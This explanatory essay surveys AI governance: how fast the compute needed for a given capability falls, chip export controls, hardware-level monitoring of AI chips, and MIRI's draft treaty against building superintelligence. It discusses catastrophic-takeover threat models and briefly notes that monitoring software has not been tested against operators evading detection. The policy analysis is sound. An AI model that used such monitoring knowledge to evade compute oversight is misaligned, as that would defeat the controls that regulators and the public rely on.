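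Nuclear weapons work offers a partial precedent. The US Department of Energy oversees safety at most of its own nuclear sites, which do not need licences from the commission that regulates commercial reactors. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to examine safety at the department's defence sites. The board can inspect the sites and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer but can reject. A similar board for government AI laboratories could at least tell legislators about a danger that the laboratory would rather keep secret. It would need access to classified work, and it could do nothing about a laboratory run by another state.

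## How much development escapes the rules, and for how long

Any one country's AI rules will miss laboratories in other countries, most small firms, and people who run model weights they have already downloaded. How much these gaps matter depends on the harm the rules are meant to prevent.

Tax law still works when some people evade it, because revenue falls only in proportion to the evasion. If people hide 5 percent of their income, the government loses about 5 percent of the tax. Similarly, a rule that stops nine-tenths of the fraud committed with AI prevents roughly nine-tenths of the damage. But a ban meant to prevent one catastrophe may fail if it misses a single project.

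*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty built around this difference. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI much better than people at all intellectual work) with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Scher and colleagues therefore want a treaty that nobody ever breaks. The main nuclear treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but it would fail this standard because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons.

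Partial coverage can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose 100 projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. Rules that stopped 90 of the projects would cut this to 40 percent, and rules that stopped 99 would cut it to 5 percent. If every project that reached a certain capability would cause a catastrophe, stopping the leaders would only delay it until another project reached that capability. The delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to make such systems safe.

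### How governments could lose the option

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to later. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, assumes they would ban training above a compute threshold and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. These controls get harder to impose as developers need less compute, as chips spread, and as researchers publish methods that anyone can use. Companies and smaller groups already publish work on training a model across several distant sites, which makes a single large data centre less necessary.

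Barnett identifies 15 ways to lose the option and rates how hard each would be to undo. Barnett considers progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses to admit inspectors can change its mind. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that a developer has deleted them all.

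Barnett also warns that governments may not notice when they pass the point of no return, and advises them to act early. Someone could use that advice to justify almost any restriction at any time, but most of the measures Barnett recommends for now are fairly mild, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities.

### How fast the necessary compute is falling

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, and at the high end about 1.7 × 10²⁴.

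Researchers have made these estimates in two main ways. One is to choose a level of performance, find the least compute that any model had needed to reach it by each date, and draw a line through the results. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) did this for models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index of ten benchmarks. Depending on the level of performance, the compute needed fell by an estimated factor of 2 to 30,000 a year, with a median of 16. An average weighted toward levels with more data was 57, which Scher rounded to 60.

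A couple of unusual models can distort a trend line. Anson Ho gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. If compute needs fell that fast every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

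The other method fits an equation to data from many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F, and to the quality of its developer's methods, b:

C = k × log F + b.

If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with 10^(Δb/k) times less compute. This factor depends heavily on k, which measures how much extra compute helps. If Δb is 1, compute needs fall tenfold when k is 1 and a hundredfold when k is 0.5. The researchers estimated k from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

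| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | The first stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, equation | Mostly the first stage | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Mostly the first stage | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, direct comparison | Mostly the first stage, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200 for Scher's overall estimate of 20 |
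| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess, 2026) | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study stops before the first reasoning models. Scher measures how quickly developers catch up with a level others have already reached, which is easier than reaching it first because a developer can, for example, train a small model on a larger one's answers. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. He suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. Newer models may also look more efficient than they are because their developers trained them to do well on the benchmarks.

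One critic told Scher that such a wide range of results showed the method was unreliable. Yet for one level of performance, the critic predicted that compute needs would fall by a factor of about 13 in the following year, while Scher predicted 20. Both thought a factor of 3 was too low for catching up. Prices offer weaker support for fast progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but only about 3 after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition. These are the costs of running models, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

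A regulator worried about small developers copying a dangerous model should pay most attention to the catch-up rate. But that rate depends on small developers having larger models to learn from. If a rule prevented developers from building those larger models, or from letting others train on the models' answers, small developers would probably progress more slowly.

### When eight chips would be enough

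Eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI, cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. Each has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If they reach 40 percent of that speed, then in a year they perform

8 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²³ operations.

A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today therefore needs 1,000 times as much compute as they can use. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, they can reach the capability after ln 1,000 / ln r years. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, so a developer whose budget stays the same would get there a little sooner.

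| Fall in compute needed per year | Years until a year on eight H100s is enough, from 10²⁶ | From 10²⁶, with hardware also improving | From 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

Ho's best guess of 10 gives three years. His range runs from 2, which gives ten years, to 50, which gives less than two. The last column is there because nobody knows how much compute the first catastrophically dangerous model will need.

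All these figures assume that efficiency improves at a steady rate and that small training runs benefit as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt the second assumption. In training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, transformers, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than the design they replaced. In runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, they needed 26 times less. Someone with eight chips may therefore gain much less than the headline rate. However, the experiments were tiny, and the researchers had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of commercial models.

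The developer would face obstacles besides compute. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to train today's largest models, so efficient methods would have to make models smaller as well as shorten training. The developer would also need suitable data and a method that works. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and test the biggest past advances. A small group probably couldn't have discovered them, though it could have copied them after publication.

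Other developments would shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress at the slowest rate in the table. A comparable breakthrough could come with little warning. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, a threefold annual fall in compute needs would become ninefold, and a wait of 6.3 years would shrink to 3.1. A group with 80 H100s instead of eight would wait one year less at the middle rate and two years less at the slowest.

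### Few developers, but a short delay

Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one, because they can download one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. The gap depends on what researchers measure. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for skills useful in cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. The longer estimates probably reflect real ability better.

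If a rule covers only the leading closed models, a similar capability may be free to download within a year, well before eight chips could train it. The companies that publish downloadable models still need large data centres, so there are few enough of them to regulate, but many are in China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. For the near future, which governments take part matters more than how many hobbyists a rule misses.

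The supply of chips is concentrated too. A few factories make nearly all the best AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the chips' computing power. But the world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If one in a thousand of those chips went missing, the missing chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, however small their share.

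### Controls on chips and rented computing

Governments can slow the spread of computing power more easily than the spread of ideas. For years the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The November 2026 rule that dropped the export control on model weights is also meant to close this gap. It brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the Commerce Department's announcement (BIS, 2026).

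An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies that are based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose parent firms are. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores 15,824, so about 758 H100s reach the threshold. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take about 8,000 H100s, so the rule should catch frontier training without affecting most ordinary customers. If an operator links several data centres to work as one, their computing power counts together.

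The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that traders there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if they meet certain conditions. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.

These controls should slow some Chinese developers, but they depend on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how dangerous its model is. An American company would not need a licence under this rule even to train the riskiest model in the world. The government can also loosen the controls as easily as it can tighten them. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than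 the H100.

Barnett would go further and limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips. They could rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would make chips easier for regulators to locate, but it would also make universities and start-ups dependent on a few cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

### Building checks into the hardware

Even if a government knows where the chips are, it must still find out what they are being used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware. Some already exist, such as cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters in data centres. In cooperative data centres, software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to evade detection.

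Two rival states would want a check that is harder to fool, such as a circuit inside each chip that counts operations and stops the chip when its allowance runs out. One design would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. But Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such circuits, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them.

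Hardware checks would take between five and a half and eight years to arrive. Even if compute needs fell by only a factor of three each year, they would fall more than 400-fold in five and a half years. The checks would arrive too late to stop the first small developers from catching up, unless governments also slowed the fall in compute needs. They would be more useful for monitoring the large data centres that train frontier models.

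Whoever controls the licences for such circuits could switch off another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories, and criminals would try to steal that power. Ansari thinks a realistic aim is hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, which is similar to the standard nuclear inspectors rely on.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose combines most of these measures. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and would press other countries to join. It would last until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe to build, which might take decades. People could keep using existing models, but the limits on new training would be strict.

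| Limit | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Training above this needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| 10²³ operations | Nobody may train an existing model further by more than this amount |
| 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may train a model with more than this amount |
| 16 H100s or the equivalent | Anyone with a larger group of chips must keep it in a monitored facility |

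The draft bans all training runs above a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the permitted compute. A group of 16 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about five years to reach the limit, which is why the draft leaves smaller groups unmonitored.

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors could then enforce the treaty by counting chips and operations.

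Limits on compute alone would gradually stop working as methods improved. If compute needs fell by a factor of 3 each year, officials could keep the same protection only by lowering the largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored from 16 H100s to one within about two and a half years. If compute needs fell by a factor of 60 each year, they would have to do this within eight months. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

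Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would monitor these people through interviews and intelligence work, and would protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

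Scientists have good reasons to object to restrictions on algorithm research. Researchers often can't know in advance whether a better way to train a medical model will also improve a chatbot, and a ban broad enough to be safe would stop a lot of harmless work. In the United States, a requirement to get permission before publishing an algorithm could raise the same free-speech problem as the old encryption controls. Governments have long restricted some nuclear research, but far more people work with machine learning, and they can often test an idea on a rented computer. Interviews with researchers would also reveal less as AI systems took over more of the research.

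The draft would also give governments new powers to monitor people. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and officials would keep track of researchers who had done nothing wrong. An authoritarian government could easily use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, because people would be monitored whether or not the threat was real.

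The treaty would have other drawbacks. The world would give up whatever benefits more capable models could bring, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt a project in other ways, which Barnett says might in extreme cases include military force. A threat to attack another country's data centres could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent, especially if the evidence against that country was ambiguous.

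Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign the full treaty. They suggest starting with confidence-building and openness between governments, as earlier arms-control agreements did. Barnett proposes that the two countries tell each other where their largest AI data centres are. These first steps are much easier to defend than the treaty, because governments could use the information to enforce ordinary safety rules even if they never agreed to a ban.
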